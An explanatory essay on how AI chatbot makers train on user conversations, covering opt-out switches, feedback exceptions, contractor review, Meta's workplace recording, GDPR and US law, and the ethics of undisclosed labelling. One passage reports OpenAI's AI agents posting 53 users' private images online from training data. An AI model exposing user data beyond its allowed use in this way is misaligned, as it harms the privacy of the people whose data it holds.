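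A single training switch rarely covers all of a user's data. ChatGPT has a separate control for voice, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has another for additional material from the user's programming environment. People who use ChatGPT without signing in must choose separately in each browser. In Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive work, OpenAI may train on a personal account's sessions even with the main switch off, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic also makes an exception for Claude. According to its page *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that help enforce its rules.

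Turning off Gemini's Keep Activity setting opts the user out of training, but it also stops Gemini from saving new chats to their history and disconnects it from services such as Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. Engadget's claim that opting out shouldn't affect everyday use is too optimistic for Gemini. A user who leaves Keep Activity on may want the chat history but not want to train a model, so their choice is as hard to interpret as an accepted code suggestion. ChatGPT users, by contrast, can turn training off and keep their history.

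Even with Keep Activity off, Google may process chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains that Gemini's settings do not control this processing. In the EU and UK, Google relies on consent to use audio and live recordings to improve its services, but it relies on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require the user's agreement, to improve its models with written chats.

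Companies differ in whether they train on uploaded files. OpenAI may train on images and files that people add to a conversation, depending on their settings. Microsoft says it does not train Copilot's generative models on uploaded files, whatever the user's settings.

### The feedback exception

Users who have turned training off can still add a conversation to the training data by rating an answer. OpenAI can train on an entire conversation if the user gives one response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. When a Claude user rates a response this way, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it for training. It first separates the feedback from the user's ID.

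Google's exception can cover more than the conversation the user is rating. If Keep Activity is off and the user submits feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. For example, if someone asks Gemini about a rash in the morning and reports an error in a lasagne recipe that evening, Google also collects the question about the rash. Human reviewers may read this material, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

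The companies have a good reason to collect some context, because a thumbs-down is useless for training without the answer and the request that led to it. Meta's reward model for heart reactions used up to ten earlier turns. It is harder to see why a developer needs the turns after the rated answer, or an unrelated chat from the same morning. OpenAI uses a narrower rule in its Playground, where programmers try out its models. Clicking thumbs-down there gives the user the option to share the conversation up to that point.

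If people who turn training off rated answers as often as the developers in the Google study, the exception would make about one in 50 of their conversations available. It would also worsen the selection bias. An AI developer can compare other users' rated conversations with their unrated ones, but from people who turn training off, it would mostly see conversations they felt strongly enough to rate.

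The exception applies to business accounts too. Anthropic sets the same five-year limit in the commercial version of *Is my data used for model training?* and says it may train on conversations that come with feedback. One employee can therefore make a conversation available for training by clicking a rating button, even though the default would have excluded it. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can prevent this by disabling the rating buttons for everyone in the organisation.

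### What opting out leaves behind

When a ChatGPT user opts out of training, OpenAI stops training on new conversations, but older ones remain available to it. If the user deletes them, OpenAI removes them from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons or has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* points out that a deleted chat may therefore survive in a dataset.

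The other companies have similar limits. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Anthropic will not use a deleted conversation in future training, but it keeps the models it has already trained. Meta's promise for Muse is broader because turning the switch off also applies to earlier interactions, though it can't undo completed training.

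Training is hard to undo because a model doesn't store each example separately. A single thumbs-down slightly changes many of a reward model's parameters, and the developer then uses the reward model's scores to train the language model. To remove the effect of that click exactly, the developer would have to retrain both models without it. A user who opts out can keep later conversations out of the training data, but this doesn't remove the effect of earlier ones on models already trained.

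De-identification makes withdrawal even harder. It protects people by breaking the link between their names and their data, but the company needs that link to find the data when someone asks to withdraw it. The company also needs the link to warn people when something goes wrong, as OpenAI found in September 2026.

OpenAI disclosed that month that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites as unlisted links. The agents had found the images in the company's training data. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, the images came from users who had not opted out. The hosting sites removed most of them, but some were still online when OpenAI made its announcement.

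PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not notify the people affected because its technical approach and privacy policy prevented it from "reassociating" the images with whoever had provided them. OpenAI declined to tell reporters whether the images showed real people. Its anonymisation process removes metadata, names and contact details, but a photograph of a face can identify someone without any of these.

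The risk to any one user was tiny, since ChatGPT has more than 900 million users and OpenAI has found 53 images so far. But users had at most allowed their data to be used for training, and none could have agreed to an agent putting their pictures on the internet. OpenAI called this an inappropriate use of the data.

### Who reads the chats

Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full. Many people might assume that only software processes their conversations. The contractors summarise what the user wanted, then rate four possible answers from 1 to 7, according to Tom's Guide's *Humans may be reading your ChatGPT prompts*. They reportedly earn over $50 an hour.

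This combines passive collection with ordinary paid annotation, because a contractor judges a request that the user didn't mean to supply for labelling. As in the ECHO study, the outside annotators have to guess what someone else wanted. OpenAI often gives its reviewers a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT, which may help them guess. The summary can reveal the user's profession or rough location, so more accurate labels may mean less privacy for the user.

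OpenAI hides usernames and filters names, addresses and other identifying details out of conversations. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifying information, particularly in short conversations. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that some users had asked ChatGPT to keep their conversations confidential.

One argument for the work is that it could make chatbots safer. Under the guidelines, reviewers should mark down flattery and answers that validate irrational thoughts. Users often like such answers, so thumbs ratings can't reliably correct these faults. A developer could pay people to write requests instead of using real users' requests, but invented requests may not contain the situations in which a chatbot does the most harm.

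The notice is the weaker point. When 404 Media, which published Cox's report, asked OpenAI whether it had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company did not answer directly. After publication, it pointed to a page on its website that mentions human review to "improve model performance". OpenAI lists this among the reasons staff and outside contractors may access content, with an exception for people who have opted out. But it doesn't mention human readers in its help article on the training setting, where someone deciding whether to opt out would most likely look.

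Google is more direct, and warns people in its privacy notice not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but lets them access some of it for projects on personalising its AI.

Human reviewers may still read some chats after a user turns off training on their data. Google's reviewers may do so to protect the company, its users and the public. Microsoft's reviewers may do so when they investigate suspected violations of Copilot's rules, according to Business Today.

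### How much users know

The evidence from these reports about what users know is anecdotal. Someone who works with the Project Lily prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Even Kantrowitz, a technology journalist, was surprised to learn in March 2026 that the leading developers train on chats by default, so many other people probably don't know either.

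The requests for confidentiality are harder to interpret. A user who asks ChatGPT to keep something between them may believe that nobody else can read it, or may just be asking it not to bring the subject up again, or talking to it as they would to a friend.

Studies of privacy policies can't settle the question either, because they examine what companies disclose, not what users understand. The number of users who turn training off would be more informative, but those who leave it on include both people who don't know about the setting and people who don't mind. A company could separate the two groups by asking a random sample of users whether their own account allows training and comparing the answers with the actual settings. It could also ask whether they think a person might read their chats, since someone may know about the training but not about the human readers.

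### Other people's information

A user's settings also apply to information about people who never used the product. A landlord who asks a chatbot to write to tenants may include their names, flat numbers and late payments. The landlord can turn training off, but the tenants can't, and they will probably never learn that the conversation took place.

Google tells users to get permission before they record other people in a live conversation or use their faces or voices. This is reasonable for a planned recording but difficult for features that collect whatever is visible. When Gemini operates an Android app for a user, it takes screenshots that can include anything shown in the app, such as a friend's messages. If Keep Activity is on, reviewers look at these screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services.

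Gemini can also start listening by accident, such as when a noise resembles "Hey Google". If Keep Activity is on, Google uses transcripts of these recordings to reduce such errors, in effect treating them as examples of when Gemini should not have activated. These transcripts could include the speech of a visitor who never used Gemini.

### Recording people at work

In April 2026, Meta told employees about the Model Capability Initiative, a programme that recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on the work computers of staff in the US. Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* quotes the company's explanation that agents need real examples of how people use computers. TechRadar's *‘Simply by doing their daily work’* covers an internal memo that told staff they could help Meta's models "simply by doing their daily work".

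Such recordings show what a person did, while preference data shows which output they liked. Each recording pairs a screen with the person's next action, which a developer can treat as the right answer for that screen. Tencent's Echo system used programmers' later code in much the same way. As with Echo, the person's action isn't always the right one, since people click the wrong menu or take a slow route because they don't know the shortcut.

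Meta's employees knew about the recording but at first could not refuse it. They worried it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared they were training their own replacements. Meta said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme (Mathur, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*).

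In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask for a permanent exemption, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. A pause works only if the employee knows that something sensitive is about to appear, so it would not help with a private message that arrives during other work.

Later that month, a Meta engineer found that people across the company could access the recorded data, which reportedly included private conversations. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had earlier assured a colleague that the data was "tightly controlled". Meta switched the programme off within hours, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*. The programme was still suspended two months later.

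A Meta manager said in July that the company had not used the recordings to train its latest models, but Bosworth reportedly told staff the same month that they had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true if researchers had used the recordings only in experiments, but Meta has not explained what it did with them.

Meta has said that if it restarted the programme, taking part would be optional. Employees might still find it hard to refuse, especially because the company was preparing to lay off about 10% of its workforce when the recording began.

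## What the law requires

In the European Union, a company needs a legal ground to use personal data, and consent is only one of six. The United States has no such general rule, and its consumer law mostly applies when a company has misled people. Under both systems, a company may be able to train on labels that users never knowingly gave.

### A copied answer under the GDPR

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter to their landlord and then copies the answer. The company stores the conversation with the tenant's account number and a note that they copied the answer, then uses many such records to train a reward model.

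Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, including indirectly through an account number. The record is therefore personal data, even though it shows the copying only as a yes or a no. Replacing the account number with a random code doesn't change this as long as the company can match the two. If the company destroys the link, the data may still be personal, because the letter may contain the tenant's name and address. A count of copies would usually be anonymous, but a reward model has to be trained on the answers themselves.

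The trained model can be personal data too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting training subjects' personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant (*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, 2024). A reward model is easier to defend as anonymous than a chatbot because it outputs only a number. But someone might still use its scores to work out whether a particular conversation was in the training data, and the EDPB expects developers to test for this kind of attack.

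Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear action. The regulation's introductory recitals rule out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity, so a user who never finds the training switch has not consented. Copying the letter is a clear action, but it shows only that the tenant wants the letter. The company could get valid consent by asking beforehand whether it may train on what the tenant writes and copies, and letting them refuse without losing the service. If the tenant later withdrew consent, the training already done would remain lawful.

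A company that trains by default needs a different ground, usually "legitimate interests". The EDPB sets out three conditions, all of which the company must meet:

1. It has a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, real and precisely stated.
2. It needs the personal data to pursue that interest.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override its own.

The first condition is the easiest to meet. The EDPB lists developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of a possible legitimate interest. The company should still state a specific aim, such as training the chatbot to write letters that people find useful, because "improving AI" is too vague to weigh against anything.

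The second condition is harder to meet. The company has to show that training on copies would achieve its aim and that no less intrusive method would. If people copy letters far more often than explanations they liked just as much, the company may struggle to show that copying measures usefulness. A less intrusive method would be to ask for volunteers. Meta trained its heart model on a million examples, and a chatbot with 100 million users could collect that many if the most willing 1% gave one example each. The company might fairly object that volunteers are unrepresentative, but the same objection applies to people who copy answers.

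The outcome may depend on how well the alternative has to work. The EDPB refers to less intrusive methods that would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". But in a footnote it quotes a 2008 opinion by an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who thought an alternative only had to work adequately, even if the more intrusive method worked better. The company could win under the EDPB's wording by showing that volunteers' data produced a slightly worse reward model, but that probably wouldn't be enough under the adviser's standard.

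The third condition requires weighing the kind of data, the possible consequences and what users could reasonably expect. The EDPB says that mentioning a use of data in a privacy policy isn't enough by itself to make people expect it. It also considers whether the data will change the service for one user or for every customer. The tenant might expect the chatbot to remember that they like short letters, but not expect their copying to affect the letters it writes for strangers.

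Courts have not clearly settled when legitimate interests justify using people's data to improve products or train AI. In a 2023 case about Meta's use of data from other websites and apps, the Court of Justice accepted that product improvement could be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this could override users' rights, given the scale of the processing and that users could not reasonably expect it. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted legitimate interests as the ground for Meta to train AI on adults' public posts and refused to stop the training. Copy records from one chatbot are narrower than the data in the 2023 case but more private than the posts in the Cologne case.

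A company can strengthen its case with safeguards that go beyond what the GDPR requires. The EDPB suggests, for example, an unconditional opt-out before training begins, a delay between collecting and using the data, and replacing real names with invented ones. A company would have a reasonable case if it did all this and explained the training beside the copy button, but a weak one if it mentioned "improving our services" deep in a policy and kept the conversations for years.

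Article 9 prohibits the use of especially sensitive data, including information about health or religion, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. If the tenant's letter complains that mould is worsening their asthma, the company needs one of these exceptions as well as a legitimate interest.

Purpose limitation restricts the reuse of old data. Suppose the company first logged copies to check that the button worked. Before training on those logs, it would have to consider how closely the two purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data and the consequences for users. Testing a button has little to do with training on private letters, so the company would probably need consent. It could have avoided this problem by announcing the training from the start.

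When a company collects data from users, Article 13 requires it to tell them its purposes, its legal ground, how long it will keep the data and what rights they have. It doesn't have to list the categories of data, presumably because people usually know what they are handing over, but they usually don't know this when they copy text. A notice that the company trains on "interactions" might satisfy Article 13 without making the tenant aware that these include copying. A regulator could still object, because the GDPR also requires fairness, and the EDPB treats unexpected or misleading processing as unfair. The company may also have to inform the landlord named in the letter, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

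When a company relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 gives people a right to object. The tenant would have to give a reason related to their own situation, such as a dispute over an eviction. The company would then have to stop processing the tenant's data unless it had compelling grounds that outweighed the tenant's interests. An opt-out switch is more generous because it requires no reason. An objection doesn't oblige the company to change the reward model if the model is anonymous. Otherwise, the company may have to remove the tenant's data from the model, but how much it must do is uncertain.

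Recording when users copy text can also fall under the e-privacy directive, the EU law behind cookie banners. A company generally needs consent to read information from someone's device unless this is strictly necessary for the service they requested. A script that reports keyboard shortcuts or mouse paths could well need consent, whatever the company's legal basis under the GDPR.

### What regulators can do about unlawful training

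A regulator that finds a violation can fine the company, restrict its use of the data or order it to delete part of the dataset. The EDPB accepts that, if partial deletion isn't possible, a regulator may order the company to delete the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate.

The EDPB also considers a company that trains a model unlawfully but anonymises it before deploying it. If using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use, and the earlier violation should not affect it. This could weaken the penalty for unlawful passive labelling. A company might have to delete the copy records and the reward model. But it could argue that it can keep the chatbot it improved with the reward model's scores, because the chatbot contains none of the tenant's data.

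Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It accused the company of five violations:

- not showing that it had identified a legal ground for training ChatGPT's models before it began using personal data
- failing to explain its data use properly in its privacy policy
- having no system to check users' ages
- not reporting a data breach of March 2023 to the Garante
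- not running a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the Garante's whole decision, including the fine, because the Garante had lacked the power to make it. When a company has its main or only EU establishment in one country, that country's regulator normally leads on cross-border cases. On 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had notified OpenAI of the charges, the Irish regulator told OpenAI that it recognised the company's Irish subsidiary as that establishment. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before 15 February. The court disagreed, finding that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland.

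The judge annulled the fine without examining the alleged violations, so the annulment doesn't mean that OpenAI had a valid ground for training. The fine is also no longer a precedent against OpenAI.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It would add an article to the GDPR allowing companies to claim a legitimate interest when they need personal data to develop or operate AI.

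The article's status changed between drafts in the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026), on the European Law Blog, reports that a February 2026 draft kept the article, a May draft reduced it to a recital, and a September draft restored it as Article 88 bis. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The article is not yet law. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* in The Brussels Times. The EU adopted a separate part of the package, on its AI rules, in June.

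Critics differ on how much Article 88 bis would change. The privacy group noyb argues that companies would have a presumption that their interest overrides users' rights, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). According to the European Law Blog article, such a presumption would cover only the first of the three conditions, so companies would still have to show that they need the data and that users' rights don't outweigh their interest. This reading seems better founded, because the proposal doesn't change the wording of the existing test. But the article warns that settling the first condition in advance could influence how regulators judge the other two.

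For copied answers, the law would formally change little, because the first condition was already the easiest to meet. The practical effect could be larger if companies took the new article as permission and regulators became reluctant to challenge them. Article 88 bis would also bring in users' prompts and interactions, because it covers "operation" as well as development.

The Council would also allow some use of sensitive data that remains in AI datasets. A recital excludes data that people provide to a system while using it, so this exception would not cover information about the tenant's asthma.

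noyb also objects that identifiers such as user IDs would often fall outside the GDPR. The Society for Computers & Law, in *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026), reports instead that the Council kept the definition of personal data and added a provision on when a person is identifiable. Both could be right, because the new provision could narrow how regulators apply an unchanged definition. An April note from the Council of the EU focuses on whether pseudonyms protect people's identities from anyone other than the company in control of the data. If the final law follows that approach, little would change for a chatbot company that can match its own codes to accounts. It could matter more for an outside firm that receives the coded conversations.

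### Promises and disclosure in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to opt out of AI training. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, FTC staff warned in a blog post that a company may break this law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The FTC took a similar position in 2004, when it brought a case against the education company Gateway Learning for applying a looser privacy policy to data it had already collected.

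This approach protects people from broken promises more than from passive labelling itself. If a chatbot company promised not to train on conversations and later rewrote its policy, using the old copy records without clear notice and agreement would be risky. A company whose terms had always mentioned training on interactions would be in a much stronger position, even if few users had read them. When the FTC does act, it can require a company to delete models, as it did in a 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum, which had built facial recognition models from users' photos.

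Some states require more disclosure. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies covered by its privacy law to state whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Californians can also stop companies from selling their data and ask them to delete it, but they have no general right to stop a company from training its own models on their chats.

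### Unpaid work and *Rojas-Lozano v. Google*

One American plaintiff argued that passive labelling was unpaid work. Gabriela Rojas-Lozano had to type two reCAPTCHA words when she signed up for a Gmail account in August 2014. She sued on behalf of users generally, claiming that Google had obtained free labour by hiding that only one word served security and that it profited from the other. In *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc* (2016), the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case and did not let her amend the complaint.

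At this stage the court had to treat the facts in the complaint as true, so it did not decide whether Google had told users enough. It found that her California claims would fail even if Google had kept quiet, for four main reasons:

- **The omission was not material.** Rojas-Lozano did not claim that she would have refused to type the word if she had known its purpose. Her lawyer admitted that he had not asked her.
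- **She had lost nothing.** Google's profit was not her loss, and the complaint gave no reason to think that a reasonable consumer would expect payment for a few seconds of typing.
- **The practice was not unfair.** She had identified no law that entitled someone who was not an employee to payment for typing a word. The court also counted the free email account and better Google Books and Maps as benefits to users.
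- **The consumer law didn't apply.** reCAPTCHA was neither a "good" nor a "service" under the California statute she relied on.

The last reason surprised the law professor Eric Goldman. In his 2016 blog post *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs*, he observed that this reasoning creates a third category of dealings with customers, outside the usual rules for goods and services, and predicted that defendants would cite it.

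The reasoning on unpaid work would apply even more strongly to copied answers, because copying takes no extra time. Comparing two long answers may take a minute, but the user still isn't an employee. Part of the reasoning has weakened, though, because the court drew on decisions that employers need not pay for trivial amounts of time. In 2018, in a case against Starbucks that the court had mentioned in a footnote, the California Supreme Court held that an employer must pay for a few minutes of work it regularly requires after a shift.

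Other parts fit chatbots less well. A paying subscriber has not received a free account in return for the label. A chatbot is also easier to describe as a service than a one-off puzzle is, and the court thought even Gmail would have been "a closer question". Most importantly, Rojas-Lozano's lawyer never asked whether knowing would have changed what the user did, and a chatbot user may have a believable answer. The tenant could say that they would have turned training off or left out their asthma, whereas a word from an old newspaper reveals nothing about the person typing it.

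That points towards a privacy claim rather than a wage claim, but privacy claims can fail too. In 2022 the same court dismissed a lawsuit accusing Google of secretly spying on Android phone users, according to Inside Class Actions' *Court Tosses Android Lockbox Secret Spying Program Class Action* (2022). The court allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint but expected its faults to be hard to fix.

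## The ethics of unannounced labelling, unpaid work and the alternatives

A company that trains on the answers users copy without telling them, or tells them only deep in its terms, may be acting legally but still treating them unfairly. Defenders of the practice argue that it barely burdens users, gives them better models, records natural behaviour and rests on terms they accepted. The strength of these arguments depends largely on what data the company keeps and whether it could have asked for consent.

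### Small costs and shared benefits

When the tenant copies a letter to the landlord, logging the copy takes none of the tenant's time. If the company kept only a count of copies, it would be hard to say what the tenant had lost.

Critics reply that small harms add up over a billion users. If a labelling prompt took one second, a billion people would together lose about 280,000 hours. But each person would lose only a second, and philosophers disagree about whether many trivial losses can add up to a serious wrong. The reply is much stronger when the harm is a small chance of something serious. If each user had a one-in-a-million chance of having a private conversation exposed, about 1,000 people in a billion would suffer it. Most of this risk comes from storing the letter itself, which the company needs for training.

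The tenant may also benefit from a better chatbot, but would get the same benefit after opting out, because one record among millions makes no noticeable difference to the model. The benefit exists only if enough other people contribute. People accept some compulsory contributions to shared goods, such as taxes, but voters can change a tax, while a company sets its own terms and keeps the profits.

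Another objection is that the company uses people for an end they did not choose. It draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat another person merely as a means. The best reply is that businesses do this constantly without harm. A baker who notices that the rye bread sells out will bake more of it, and nobody thinks the baker needs the customers' consent. But customers expect a baker to notice what sells, and the baker doesn't keep what they write. The end can matter too. A tenant who is happy to help a chatbot write better complaints might not want to help it write eviction notices.

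### Accepted terms and an unknowing vote

Users accepted the terms, and people often bind themselves to contracts they haven't read, such as car hire agreements. Explaining everything could make matters worse. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US government on research ethics, has noted that irrelevant information lengthens consent forms and arguably makes consent less effective.

That is a good argument for short notices, but it doesn't justify leaving the important point until page 12. Accepting terms without reading them is a reasonable way to agree to what you would expect them to contain. Someone hiring a car expects to pay for damage, but would not expect the company to keep recordings of conversations in the car. For many users, training on copied text seems closer to the recordings, though nobody has good figures on what users expect. An opt-out switch doesn't help people who don't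 know about the training.

Passive labellers also unknowingly influence how a model behaves towards other people. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a rude review of their CV, enjoys it and copies it to send to a friend. The copy is a good label for what that person wanted, but they might not want the chatbot to be rude to the next job-seeker. If they knew that copying could affect the answers other people get, they might act differently.

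Defenders have a point that this change spoils the measurement for questions such as whether a code suggestion was useful. But if the developer wants to know how a model should treat everyone, the choice people make knowing the consequences is arguably the better label. The ultimatum game experiments showed that the two kinds of choice can differ, though knowing about the training doesn't guarantee careful thought. Each person's tiny influence doesn't seem a good reason to leave them uninformed, since voters also have little individual influence and still know when they are voting.

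It is less clear how much a simple notice changes behaviour. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people who thought they were testing account creation took up to 57.5% longer over CAPTCHAs than people who knew that CAPTCHAs were the subject. The music player study also found large changes in how often people rated songs. Both studies compared different explanations of what the researchers wanted or the algorithm needed, and those differences are likely to affect behaviour more than a line saying that the company trains on copied answers.

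### The rules on informed consent

Medical and social researchers have faced these questions for decades. HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives the current version of the Common Rule, the US regulation for research that federal agencies conduct or support. The rule normally requires researchers to tell people a study's purpose, procedures and risks, and that they can refuse or stop without penalty. An institutional review board (IRB), an ethics committee usually based at a university or hospital, checks the study plan.

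The board can waive consent. When Facebook ran the experiment described below, the rule set four conditions, which the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* reproduces:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. The waiver will not harm people's rights and welfare.
3. The researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver.
4. Whenever appropriate, they give people further relevant information afterwards.

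The current rule adds that if a study uses identifiable information, it must not be practicable to do it with anything less identifying.

Suppose a university wanted to train a reward model on copies from its chatbot without telling the students who use it. Counts of copies would easily meet the first condition, but letters about health or debt might not. The third condition is the hardest to meet. The university could argue that students would copy differently if they knew, but it would need some evidence, and researchers have collected more than a million chatbot conversations with consent. The university could easily meet the fourth by having the chatbot show a message. Boards may disagree about such a case, since SACHRP reports that they struggle to interpret the conditions.

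These rules usually wouldn't apply to a company doing the same thing. Health Information & the Law explains that "research" here means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalised knowledge. Improving a product usually has a different aim, and a company that takes no federal money for the work generally doesn't have to follow the rules. The tenant's risk is the same whether a university or a company stores the letter, though one can defend the different treatment by saying that customers get something from the product and can leave.

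### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The best-known test of these rules began in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) studied whether emotions spread through Facebook's News Feed, the page that shows posts from friends. For one week, they changed the feeds of 689,003 people who used Facebook in English.

Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. Each time a user in one group loaded the feed, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. In another group, negative posts were left out in the same way. Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar number of posts at random. The missing posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. The table shows the changes compared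 with the control groups, in percentage points of all words written, with the effect size in standard deviations.

| Posts reduced | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 (0.02) | +0.04 (0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 (0.008) | −0.07 (0.02) |

These effects are very small. About 620,000 of the people posted during the week, and they wrote 122 million words, or roughly 200 each, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points means about one fewer positive word for every five people. Word counts are also an imperfect measure of mood, because someone who sees fewer cheerful posts might hold back a joke without feeling any sadder.

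Kramer and colleagues argued that these small effects still mattered. They calculated that even the smallest would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. Critics can use the same arithmetic to argue that the experiment needed more care. A tiny average effect could also hide a larger effect on a few people, such as those who were already depressed.

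The researchers wrote that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, and that users gave informed consent by accepting this policy. Cornell University, where two of them worked or studied, decided that its ethics programme did not cover the experiment because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. The article's editor, Susan Fiske, told Retraction Watch that the data presumably existed before the researchers applied to Cornell's ethics board, but the article credits all three authors with designing the research.

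Critics of Facebook's published emotional contagion study focused on the lack of meaningful outside review and the fact that participants had consented to nothing beyond the terms of service, according to *Bit by Bit*'s *Emotional Contagion*. The journal did not retract the article. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, its editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule and that the journal could publish the results. But he was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

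Facebook could have done better without giving up much. It could have asked for volunteers and told them that their feeds might vary for research. This probably would not have ruined the experiment, though telling them "we will hide cheerful posts" would have. It could also have explained the study to everyone involved a week later.

Logging a copied letter is milder than this because it doesn't change what the tenant sees. Testing the resulting model on users is a closer parallel. Meta randomly gave some users a chatbot trained to earn hearts, which had produced more unsafe answers on a safety test. The people who supply passive labels may also be the subjects of such tests.

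### Do people object to experiments themselves?

Public anger about the Facebook study may have had less to do with consent than it seemed. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director had the list printed on every doctor's badge, others that the director put it on posters, and a third group that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5, participants rated the badge 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

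The difference was smaller in most other settings and close to zero for a question about basic income. In the four studies where the researchers sorted participants' comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% made this complaint when they read that the director had imposed one policy on everyone, although nobody had asked the people affected in that case either.

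Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert is bad for 30% and so is a peanut dessert, but an experiment that randomly serves one or the other is objectionable to 60%. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore compared each experiment with the policy a person liked least. Meyer's participants had each rated only one policy, so this meant pairing ratings from different people, guided by a new sample of 99. In seven of the nine scenarios, experiments then scored 3.48 on average and the worst policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They considered the hospital and drug scenarios flawed in other ways, for example because only the director who runs an experiment knowingly withholds a safety measure from some patients.

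*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) tested the two explanations against each other and reported that some people object to an experiment while approving of both policies. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) presented one exact repeat of an earlier study and six variations. Only the exact repeat found the aversion, according to *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, an article from Aarhus BSS, part of the university of two of the paper's co-authors. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) objects that the variations changed many details at once and that some of the variations' measures did show aversion. The effect therefore seems real in the original medical scenarios, but it's uncertain how far it extends.

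People also sometimes choose an experiment they disapprove of. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) studied choices about a German programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. When asked for the most moral way to introduce it, 39% of participants picked an experiment over a single policy for everyone, but 61% picked the experiment when asked what they would choose. In another group, whose choices could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% picked it, as did 67% of a small group of policy experts. However, these people were choosing for others and could earn money from the information, so the results are weak evidence of whether they would agree to be subjects themselves.

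None of this work covered training data, but it does suggest that public anger is an unreliable measure of how badly a company has behaved. A company that gives an untested chatbot to everyone has no more consent than one that tries it on half of its users, and learns less. If people complain mainly about the test, companies have a reason to test in secret or not at all.

### How many hours did reCAPTCHA take?

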